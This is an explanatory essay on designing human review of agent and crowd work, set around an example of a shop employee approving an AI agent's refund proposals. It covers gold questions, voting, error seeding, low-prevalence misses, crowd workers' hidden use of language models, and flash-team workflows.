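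This saving also made some errors harder to catch, as Wu and colleagues illustrate with *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who had only the passage would have had little reason to object. The next level used summaries instead of the passage, so a summary that repeated the marriage proposal would have been faithful to its input. Every reviewer could correctly approve her own piece by OpenAI's standard, and the final summary of the book could still include the mistaken proposal.

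To evaluate the finished summaries, OpenAI had two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full. They scored the book summaries significantly lower than labellers had scored work on any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from level to level. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Readers complained that many summaries missed the essence of the story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Such an omission is hard to catch at any single level, because the importance of a detail depends on the rest of the book.

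The labellers also judged less reliably when they worked from less coherent summaries, agreeing with one another less often. Wu and colleagues considered having labellers instead judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and opening the original text when something looked contradictory or confusing. They thought this might reduce the accumulation of errors, but they did not try it, partly because of the model's limited capacity and partly because it would have made the labellers' job harder.

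The system let a person who doubted a fact in the final summary trace it down through the levels to the original passage. This was useful for checking what the summary included. A suspicious reader could trace the engagement back to the dance, but she couldn't discover this way that the summary had left out a presidency.

### Showing people a summary of the whole

The labellers at OpenAI read summaries of what came earlier in a book, but not of what came later. Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, had already tried giving people both kinds of summary. Their participants rated how important each scene was in a 104-minute film and a 4,193-word short story.

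The story, Barbara D'Amato's *Hard Feelings*, shows why this is difficult. Two police officers face an inquiry over a man they left in a burning flat. The female officer remembers that his forehead was cold, which would mean he was already dead, but the male officer remembers that it was warm. He had just been handling snow and she had been touching a hot wall, so the same skin felt different to each of them. Early in the story, the male officer rolls another man in the snow because his hair and jacket are on fire. Someone who reads only that scene can't know that the snow will matter.

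In a *context tree*, workers first build a summary from the bottom up. For the story, each worker summarised four neighbouring passages, then others voted for the best summaries and combined three at a time, until one summary covered the whole story. Workers then rated importance from the top down. They read the summaries above a given part of the story, described the most important event in each section below, and rated its importance from 1 to 7. Software scaled the ratings so that no scene could outrank the section that contained it.

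Verroios and Bernstein compared these ratings with those of four experienced freelancers who had read the whole story or watched the whole film. The scene with the snow made the top five on both lists. For short lists of the film's most important scenes, context-tree workers matched the freelancers' choices three to four times as well as workers who saw only four neighbouring scenes. For the story, they did about 50% better. On most lists, context-tree workers did nearly as well as crowdworkers who had seen everything.

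Verroios and Bernstein also gave some workers only the overall summary, without the top-down steps. These workers did about as well as those with the full tree on the story but much worse on the film, apparently because one paragraph left out too much of the plot. So a short case summary might be enough for a simple refund but not for a dispute with a long history. Related experiments test approval screens that show an agent's earlier steps.

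The catch is the price:

| What the raters saw | Cost for the film | Cost for the story |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring scenes | $60 | $22 |
| Summaries at every level | $210 | $70 |
| Everything | $80 | $40 |

Showing each worker the entire film was considerably cheaper than building the tree. The method makes sense only for material that is too long for any one person, which is what Verroios and Bernstein intended it for. They contrast it with systems such as Turkomatic, in which workers keep dividing a job into smaller parts. If software can't combine the parts, a single worker has to, so the job can't be bigger than one person can take in. A customer's complaint about some cups is far shorter than that, so the shop should show the whole complaint.

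### Forty-one programmers and one bug

People need time to absorb a task as well as access to all of it. From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming problems in relay. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared notes document and a shared program, then handed both to someone who had not seen the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and working code. The organisers expected a volunteer working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

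The 103 programmers who took part tried 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per problem would often have been enough for one person. But the organisers warned that this was not a fair comparison, because they had not run a controlled test of solo work, most players were new to the format, and 15 of the 40 problems never had more than five people in their chain. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person on problems like these.

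In the longest chain, 41 people spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program set the entry for a number's first digit to "false" when it should have been "true", and the error remained until the last player. Anyone who worked on the code afterwards could have read the line, but the organisers thought the problem was too big and complicated for someone to find the fault in ten minutes.

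One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other players began to label their notes so the next person knew which parts to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of solving the problem.

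The participants were producing work, and a next step that is good for a producer can be bad for a checker. A player told to "write a fast test for prime numbers" can do it well without asking whether the rest of the program is right. This makes the instruction efficient, but it also means that nobody looks for bugs. A reviewer who has a link to an agent's complete trace but only 30 seconds per case is in much the same position as the forty-first programmer.

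### The size and order of small tasks

Dividing a task does less harm when one person does all the parts. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) had 110 participants add up receipts, sort lines of text or transcribe recordings. Each participant did one of these tasks, both as a whole and in pieces. In the whole version of the arithmetic task, for example, they saw a receipt with ten items and typed the total. In the divided version, they saw one item at a time and added it to a running total.

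Working in pieces took longer overall, about 42 seconds longer for the receipt task when there were no interruptions. But participants made fewer errors on all three tasks, and 77% of them said the pieces were easier. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps moved some of the mental work onto the screen. There was also weaker evidence that interruptions delayed people less when they worked in pieces.

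This result doesn't show that small tasks help reviewers in general. The running total was all participants needed to know about the earlier items. Someone adding $4.50 to $31.20 doesn't need to know what the customer bought. Cheng and colleagues chose tasks that divide cleanly and have one correct answer, and they note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure of this kind. A refund decision is harder to divide, because the right amount can depend on a detail in the complaint that nobody thought to pass on.

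The order of the pieces also matters, mainly for speed and for how demanding the work feels. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) gave online workers short series of editing tasks. When the last task was easy, such as finding a repeated word, it took workers about 15 seconds if they had just done the same operation on other sentences, and 18 seconds if they had done different operations on the same sentence. When it was hard, such as paraphrasing, speed did not differ, but workers found the task less demanding if they had already worked on the same sentence.

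Workers also rated how much the earlier tasks had helped them with the last one. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.2 when the tasks were hard and 4.5 when they were easy. The quality of the work was the same in either order.

This suggests that a shop employee would finish simple approvals faster if they came in batches of the same kind, and would find difficult ones less tiring if everything about one customer came together. But Cai and colleagues found no order that improved the work, and they studied editing rather than approval.

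In one preliminary test, which is more relevant to reviewers, Cai and colleagues gave 264 people a single editing task on a sentence, hid the sentence, and asked which of three others was closest to it in meaning. People who had shortened the sentence did best. People who had checked it for punctuation, capital letters or repeated words did worse than chance. Cai and colleagues think these people may have picked answers containing words they remembered, and those answers were usually wrong. So a person can inspect a sentence closely enough to find a misplaced comma without taking in what it says. An employee whose job is to confirm that the refund matches the price of the order could probably fail to take in a complaint in the same way, even if it were on her screen.

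### Passing on what the requester knows

A worker may also need to know what the person who ordered the work wants. *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* (Salehi, Teevan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways for a requester to tell a hired writer how to improve a text. For early drafts, having the requester state the biggest problem took little effort and was valuable. For later drafts, highlighting the text that needed work was more useful.

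The paper tested five methods on 66 mediocre paragraphs, and limited communication could do harm when the text was already good, according to 1cademy's reading notes, *Study 1 (Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks)*. Requesters who could comment freely often made small corrections and failed to mention the major problems, according to 1cademy's *Practical implications*. This may be why a direct question about the biggest problem worked so well. According to 1cademy's *Result*, requesters took an average of 10.6 minutes to complete the task with the finished system. That is reasonable for a paragraph somebody cares about, but far too long for a refund.

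Writers and reviewers need different things from such a message. A writer who is told that the main problem is a weak opening knows where to start. A reviewer who gets a similar message from an agent ("the main uncertainty is whether the whole set broke") would know where to look only if the agent had identified the right uncertainty. In the cup example, the agent that proposed $60 presumably had no uncertainty to report.

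### Telling people what the work is for

Employers can also explain the purpose of a task, which costs almost nothing. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. One group learned that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. A second learned only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third was told the same as the second, and also that the researchers would discard their work.

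| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping cancer researchers | 81% | 46% | 68% |
| No purpose | 76% | 37% | 65% |
| Work to be discarded | 72% | 34% | 61% |

The figures for five or more images are shares of everyone in the group, including people who labelled none. A mark counted as accurate if it fell within two pixels of a cell's centre. Workers who knew the purpose were more likely to take part, labelled more images, and accepted slightly lower hourly earnings ($1.34, against $1.41 for those who were told no purpose), but they were not significantly more accurate. Workers who expected their labels to be discarded were about 7 percentage points less accurate when Chandler and Kapelner included every image and adjusted for differences between the countries.

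It makes sense that knowing the purpose did not improve accuracy. The purpose is the same in every case, like the agent's name on a refund prompt, so it can't help anyone find a particular cell. At most it can make people try harder. Here it seems to have made them work longer, which is useful if the shop needs someone to clear the queue but does little to catch the 6 wrong refunds.

Some reviewers are more like the group whose work went to waste. An employee who discovers that the software pays refunds whatever she answers has also learned that nobody uses her work, and she might well become careless. But in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, that group did not rate the task afterwards as significantly less meaningful than the group that heard no purpose did. They may have taken less care simply because they knew that nobody would check their labels. If so, an employer would get more from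 checking some of a reviewer's decisions, for instance with gold questions, than from explaining to her why they matter.

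## Quality control of crowd workers, and what it offers for reviewers

People who hire crowd workers, known as requesters, rarely meet them and often get bad work back. *Crowd-Powered Systems* (Bernstein, 2012), the doctoral thesis that describes Soylent, estimates that roughly 30% of results on open-ended tasks are poor. Requesters have therefore developed ways to tell good work from bad without redoing all of it. The shop could try most of these on its reviewer, though several depend on conditions that a refund queue may not meet.

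### Questions with known answers

A gold question is a task whose answer the requester already knows. The requester mixes gold questions, unmarked, into the real work and checks each worker's answers against the known ones. *The Future of Crowd Work*, a 2013 survey by Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, points out that gold questions take effort to write and may be impossible for tasks such as essays, which have no single right answer. Most refund decisions do have a right answer, so the shop could take old refunds that its accountant found to be wrong, give them new order numbers and put them in the employee's queue, blocking the payment in case she approves. It should also include some old refunds that were correct, or someone who refused everything would get a perfect score.

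In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The mammograms carried invented names and record numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. As a group, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and called 20% of the healthy cases abnormal. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits. But each radiologist saw only about eight of the test cases, so the results measured the department's performance and could not show how well each radiologist performed.

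The same problem would arise in the shop. If the employee catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, she scores 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points, so her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With 100 seeded errors, the range would still be 61% to 79%. A reviewer who approves everything is much easier to detect. Someone with a 70% hit rate would miss five seeded errors in a row only about once in 400 tries (0.3⁵ = 0.24%), so five straight misses are good evidence that something is wrong.

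### Three opinions instead of one

When nobody knows the right answer, a requester can give the same task to several workers and take the majority's answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) credits Snow and colleagues with showing in 2008 that non-experts' pooled judgments can match those of experts on language tasks.

Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

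0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three workers answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five such workers would reach 83.7%, and fifteen would reach 95%. Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

The gain comes entirely from workers making different mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 cases are easy to judge from the prompt, and the other 30 depend on a complaint that nobody can see. All three workers get the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong. Each worker is still right 70% of the time, but so is the majority, and hiring more workers wouldn't change that.

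At the shop, three reviewers with the same prompts would all miss the 6 look-alikes, but a majority vote would reduce wrong refusals. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of the good refunds, at least two of them will refuse only 2.8% of the good refunds, so wrong refusals would fall from 98 to about 27. The shop would pay for 25 hours of reviewing instead of 8.3, and its customers would get most of the benefit.

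Even people who can see everything tend to share mistakes. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Later experiments with pairs of searchers gave mixed results. When Soylent's workers proofread a text about the GUI, none of them knew that the letters stood for "graphical user interface", so none could tell that the author had meant the plural. Workers can also agree on purpose. One told Kittur and colleagues that people "collude to agree on wrong answers to trick the system".

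### Weighting workers by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how accurate each worker is and weights the votes accordingly, without needing any known answers. Applied to refunds, it would work like this:

1. Guess which refunds are wrong by taking the majority's answer on each.
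2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and calculate each reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate.
3. Use these rates, and the overall share of wrong refunds, to calculate the probability that each refund is wrong.
4. Recalculate the reviewers' rates from these probabilities, then the probabilities from the new rates, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol review a batch in which the algorithm estimates that 20% of refunds are wrong. It also estimates that Ann refuses 90% of the wrong refunds and 5% of the good ones, while Bob and Carol each refuse 60% of the wrong ones and 30% of the good ones. Ann refuses a particular refund, and the other two approve it. A majority vote would pay it. The algorithm compares two products:

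- If the refund is wrong: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288
- If the refund is good: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

The probability that the refund is wrong is 0.0288 ÷ (0.0288 + 0.0196), or about 60%, so Ann outvotes her two colleagues. If only 2% of refunds were wrong, as in the shop, the same three answers would give a probability of 11%, too low for her answer to prevail.

The algorithm needs no known answers because it assumes that, given the truth about a case, the workers' mistakes are independent. Its estimates can be badly wrong when workers lack the same information. Suppose three reviewers see only the prompt and catch the same 14 wrong refunds, while a fourth opens every complaint and catches all 20. None of them refuses a good refund. The first step uses the majority vote, so it labels the 6 wrong refunds that only the fourth reviewer caught as good. The other three then appear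 to have made no mistakes, while she appears to have refused 6 good refunds. The most accurate reviewer therefore gets the lowest estimated accuracy, and repeating the steps doesn't change this.

Kittur and colleagues note that gold questions can stop workers' biases from dominating the results. If the shop knows the correct answer for even a few of the look-alikes, it can see that the fourth reviewer was right.

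### Finding, fixing and verifying

Voting and weighting need answers that can be counted, such as "approve" or "refuse", but a rewritten sentence can take many acceptable forms. Soylent handled such work with a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify, using workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for microtasks:

- **Find:** About ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs attention. Soylent keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
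- **Fix:** Three to five workers revise each passage. They can read the whole paragraph but edit only the sentences in question.
- **Verify:** Three to five new workers vote on the revisions. Soylent bars anyone who wrote a revision for that paragraph.

Bernstein separated finding from fixing because workers who do both tend to pick the easiest error. He had asked one worker to proofread an error-filled paragraph from a school essay about *Of Mice and Men*. The worker corrected the spelling of "comradeship", the only word a browser would have underlined, and submitted the rest unchanged.

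In a test on five texts with 49 errors, the Find workers located 33, and the full process fixed 29 of those. This was a good result considering that 28 of the 62 different corrections workers proposed were ungrammatical. Verification did less well when Soylent shortened texts. Of 126 proposed rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical, and the Verify workers removed 19 of them along with 15 of the 89 grammatical ones. That reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29% to 20%. Judged by grammar alone, the verifiers made 33 errors, four fewer than if they had accepted everything. Some of the 15 grammatical rewrites they removed may have deserved removal, though, since workers also had to flag changes of meaning.

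Bernstein concludes that workers are better at checking than at writing. The shortening figures support this only weakly, and the form of the question may explain some of the difference from proofreading. The proofreading workers chose the best of several corrections, whereas the shortening workers flagged bad ones. This explanation is only a guess, because the texts and tasks also differed. If it is right, choosing the better of two refunds may be easier than recognizing that a single proposed refund is bad. The shop could test this by showing its employee refunds of $10 and $60 side by side.

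The refund approver does the Verify stage without anyone having done the Find stage. Soylent's verifiers voted only on proposed changes, so they had no chance to catch the 16 errors that nobody had found. Likewise, the approver sees a proposed amount but doesn't have to identify the customer's problem. Bernstein describes a remedy for lazy work, which is to ask a question that people can answer only by doing the task and whose answer can be checked, such as how many sections a Wikipedia article has. The shop could show the approver the complaint and ask how many items broke before it lets her approve the refund. If she typed "1" for a set of six, she would probably notice the problem with the $60, and if she didn't, the software could flag it.

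Such thoroughness costs money. It took Soylent 158 workers and $4.57 to shorten a three-paragraph blog post once.

### When errors are rare

Gold questions have another possible use, because people miss errors partly because errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this effect in 2005, using a search task somewhat like airport baggage screening. According to Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of them did.

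Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 with 20 people, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Six of the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues later read all 100 test mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. They did much better than the department had done in the clinic.

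| Task | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, objects | 7% | 30% (1 in 100) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (1 in 50) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

People who could correct themselves missed far fewer rare targets, which suggests that many misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "absent" and pressed it before they could stop themselves. An "undo" button that works for a minute after each approval might therefore help an employee who approves refunds every few seconds. It would probably help less with cases that need thought. Chen and Howe report that in harder searches, letting people correct or confirm their answers did not reduce the effect.

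When targets are rare, people seem mainly to want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

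All of these people were searching pictures, and a refund decision involves reading and comparing figures, so the percentages may not carry over. If they did, a more accurate agent would make its reviewer miss a larger share of errors, but fewer errors would get through in total. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that when 10% of the pictures contained a target, participants in Wolfe and colleagues' study missed 16% of the targets. At that rate, a reviewer checking 1,000 refunds from an agent that was wrong 10% of the time would miss 16 errors. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time, she would miss 3, which is nearly twice as large a share.

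### Making seeded errors resemble real ones

If people miss errors because errors are rare, adding some should help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real displays. In one half of the experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and after each of these the software circled the T. With the extra displays, the students found more of the Ts in the real ones, with hardly any false alarms.

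In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, T and O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that had appeared most often in the extra displays. This suggests that the seeded targets had taught them what to look for but had not made them more thorough in general.

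Data from a baggage-screening game suggest that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Chen and Howe hoped seeding could replace a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled their disagreements. In the other, each image went to one person, who used the time saved to search additional images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People in the second arrangement found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in sensitivity and advised against a clinical trial. Becker and colleagues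 compared people with and without seeding, not seeding with a second reader, so both results can be right.

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags, tells screeners when they have spotted a fake, and records their hit rates. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images.

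The screeners at that airport normally caught 88% of the fakes. But the raters judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for fakes projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues didn't test how this affects screeners, but they warn that screeners might search for flaws in the image instead of weapons, which would make the 88% a poor guide to how many real weapons they would find. The raters had just had an hour's lesson in spotting flaws, though, and when simply asked whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14%. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose.

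In the refund queue, the easiest errors to invent are absurd ones, such as a $6,000 refund on a $60 order. The employee could catch every one by comparing two numbers, score 100%, and go on missing broken cups. Judging by Becker's results, she might also get into the habit of checking the numbers first. A better source of seeded errors is the accountant's file of refunds that got past her, shown with the same prompts she would normally see.

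### A stage that is human only on paper

All of these methods rely on workers producing their own answers. But in 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a text summarisation task. They based this estimate on a text classifier and keystroke logs.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, made a newer measurement using a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, which they ran in July and August 2025. A script in the survey page recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted, and when they switched to another browser tab. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button from ChatGPT's interface, and deleted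 those words before submitting.

They flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. Some of them may not have used a language model, or may have used one only to polish their own writing. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The detection method was the same on both platforms, so it can't explain such a large difference between them.

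Less direct behavioural clues were much weaker. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open questions. This rule agreed with their main method for 80% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 77%. Speed was no better. The flagged participants took a median of about 10 minutes, against 6 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Many researchers assume that people who use language models work faster. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 with relevant crowdsourcing experience, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model, and 28 of those 44 counted unusually fast work as a sign of it.

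Workers who consult similar models also stop giving independent answers. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the others did. If three reviewers paste a refund request into the same chatbot, the shop pays for three votes that together provide little more information than one.

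A reviewer who does this has replaced her own judgment with a model's, though the log still records a person's approval. Her decisions might improve if the chatbot reads the complaint and she would not have. But the company can't truthfully say that a person judged the case, and if the chatbot runs on the same model as the agent that proposed the refund, it may well repeat the agent's mistake.

When a review stage requires only a click, though, a chatbot is probably not the main danger. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check whether participants had read a paragraph. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice ones carelessly. An employee who wants to save effort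 can do the same with approvals, because clicking "approve" is quicker than consulting anything. If a manager tries to prevent this by requiring a written reason for each decision, the employee can easily have a chatbot write it.

### Passing the check instead of judging

Critics of such monitoring worry that it teaches people to satisfy the check. The crowdsourcing evidence partly supports them. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's samples had an approval rate above 98%, meaning requesters had accepted nearly all their earlier work. In the Mechanical Turk group that passed this filter, five out of six people probably used a language model.

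Xu and Malkin also ran the survey on Mechanical Turk with copying and pasting disabled. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants used a language model anyway. The restriction had apparently led some people to take other shortcuts, as 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. The keystroke log was missing for 14%, perhaps because they had switched off the script that recorded it.

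Rejecting suspicious work also punishes honest people. Suppose a detector flags 80% of workers who use a language model and 10% of those who don't. If 8 out of 100 workers use one, as on Prolific, it would flag about 6 users and 9 honest workers. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen answers written with a language model, 39% had rejected submissions and the same share had blocked workers, often because the writing style seemed artificial. Some workers blame the requesters, and one told Kittur and colleagues that "too often the job itself is badly designed."

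None of these studies followed workers over time to see whether monitoring changed how they judge, so the objection is plausible but unproven. It applies more to checks on time on the page, written reasons and approval rates, which can all look good without any judgment behind them. A seeded error that looks just like a real one is harder to cheat on, because the surest way to catch it is to examine the case. People who expect no check may also take less care, as the workers who marked cells for Chandler and Kapelner did.

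How the shop uses the results also matters. If it docked the employee's pay for each look-alike she approved, she could protect herself only by refusing every full refund for a set. The manager should first have several reviewers judge the same seeded case. If only one misses it, that reviewer may need training or a rest, but if they all miss it, the manager should look at the prompt.

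## Field studies of crowd teams whose workflow did not fit the work

Gold questions and votes measure how well workers answer the question they are given, but they don't help a worker who realises that the question is wrong because of a mistake at an earlier stage. Several workers on Turkomatic, where the crowd itself divides up the job, were in this position. According to 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, they accepted a task, disliked the plan that earlier workers had left them, and emailed the researchers to suggest improvements. Having more workers vote on each step hadn't produced better plans. But 1cademy reports that when requesters edited the plan themselves, every job reached a correct solution.

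Researchers at Stanford University studied the same difficulty in teams of hired experts, whose work is harder to plan in advance than a microtask.

### What a fixed workflow did well

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) hired freelance designers, usability researchers and programmers through an online marketplace and organised them into *flash teams*. A flash team's workflow consists of blocks, each specifying its input, output, instructions and required skills. One person is responsible for completing each block. A web platform called Foundry shows the blocks on a timeline and notifies people when their turn comes.

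To turn a rough sketch into an app, for instance, a designer draws a mock-up, a usability researcher lists its faults, and the designer revises it. A programmer then builds a working version, the researcher tests it with at least three users, and the programmer fixes the problems they found.

Retelny and colleagues randomly assigned workers to six teams and asked each team to build a party-planning app. They asked all six to follow the usual design process, but gave the workflow to only three. The other three made their own plans. All six produced acceptable apps.

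| | With the workflow | Self-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by each team | 11.0, 13.9, 14.2 | 14.5, 27.5, 29.3 |
| Average hours | 13.0 | 23.8 |
| Average cost | $264 | $455 |

The team that needed the most work time with the workflow still needed 17 minutes less than the team that needed the least without it. There are 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three, so the chance that all three workflow teams would need less work than the other three by luck is 1 in 20. The researchers reported this significance level, which is the strongest an experiment this small could produce. The workflow saved paid hours, but the quickest delivery, 12 hours and 24 minutes after the start, came from a self-managed team.

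The self-managed teams also did things in the wrong order. In one case, the final user test used the mock-up, and nobody evaluated the working software. People who were waiting for a colleague tended to invent work for themselves. So one advantage of a fixed workflow is that it ensures a check happens, and at a point where it can find problems. The shop has this advantage too, since its software pays a refund only after the employee has seen it.

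### When workers could see that the plan was wrong

A workflow suits building a simple app, because designers have long agreed on the steps. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) examined what happens when the steps don't fit the work. They followed 22 workers in six teams building web projects under fixed workflows, and analysed their software activity logs, chat messages, survey answers and finished work.

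The workflow helped people coordinate here too. According to 1cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices*, which summarises the findings, the workflow gave people tasks with clear outputs and left less room for error. Teams organised by role, where people worked side by side, made inconsistent plans and missed essential steps.

If a worker at an early stage dropped out, everyone after that stage had to wait for a replacement, according to 1cademy's *Workflows Make it Difficult to Respond to Contingencies*. Early workers were also more likely to make design decisions that didn't suit the later stages, because people in different stages seldom talked while they worked. For example, a designer might draw a screen that the programmer can't build in the time allowed. By the time the programmer opens the mock-up, the designer has finished and may have left.

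1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* describes some workers who found a better way to do the job but couldn't adopt it. According to the same notes, the workflow let each person finish a step alone, which encouraged people to think about their own step and not about the final product. More context, which researchers varied in the controlled experiments, might help people consider the final product, but it would not help a programmer who already knows that the mock-up is wrong.

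Twenty-two workers are enough to show that this happens, but not how often. Web projects are also a hard case for a workflow, because teams learn much of what they need to know only once they start building. A team with a more predictable task, such as adding up receipts, would seldom need to change its plan.

### How a flash organization changes its plan

Bernstein (2017) argued in a slide presentation that the source of crowdsourcing's power also keeps it from reaching complex, open-ended goals. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports a pilot in which flash teams kept failing at such goals because nobody could list all the steps beforehand. The paper compares a flash team to an assembly line and replaces it with something closer to a film crew.

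A *flash organization* has roles, teams and a hierarchy. Strangers can work together because each knows what a designer or a team lead does, much as a new camera operator knows what a director does. When someone submits finished work, the person one level up accepts it or returns it with feedback. Anyone can also propose a change to the organization itself, using a method borrowed from software development:

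1. A member copies the current plan, including its tasks, roles and hierarchy, and edits the copy. Foundry highlights what is different.
2. The member sends the edited plan to the person one level up. Foundry announces the proposal in a chat channel that everyone can read, and anyone can comment.
3. The person one level up accepts or rejects it.
4. If the answer is yes, Foundry updates the plan, hires any new workers it calls for and notifies the members. If the proposal clashes with another change, for example because somebody has deleted the task in question, the person who accepted it sorts out the conflict.

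For small changes, such as extra time, a member can fill in a short form instead.

Three leaders from outside the research team each ran a flash organization for up to six weeks. One built an app that lets ambulance crews warn a hospital about incoming patients, another made a storytelling card game, and the third built a web portal for planning workshops at the consulting firm Accenture. Together they employed 93 crowd workers for 3,261 hours and spent about $89,000. All three reached their goals, and independent experts rated the results acceptable.

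The ambulance app team had to change its plan after its leader, a medical student, showed an early version to local users. Their feedback made clear that the design didn't accommodate the most severe injuries. He sketched new screens, and his team leads proposed 15 additional tasks to build and test them. Valentine and Bernstein call this a dramatic redesign in *Leading the Future of Work* (2025), which also uses the term "flash teams" for groups like this one. The 2014 workflow included a revision step after user testing, but that step was meant for repairing an app, and this app had to be partly rethought.

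The organizations made 566 changes in all, at a median of four a day each. Most came from the middle of the hierarchy:

| Project | Changes | From leaders | From team leads | From other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | 335 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Card game | 113 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| Workshop portal | 118 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
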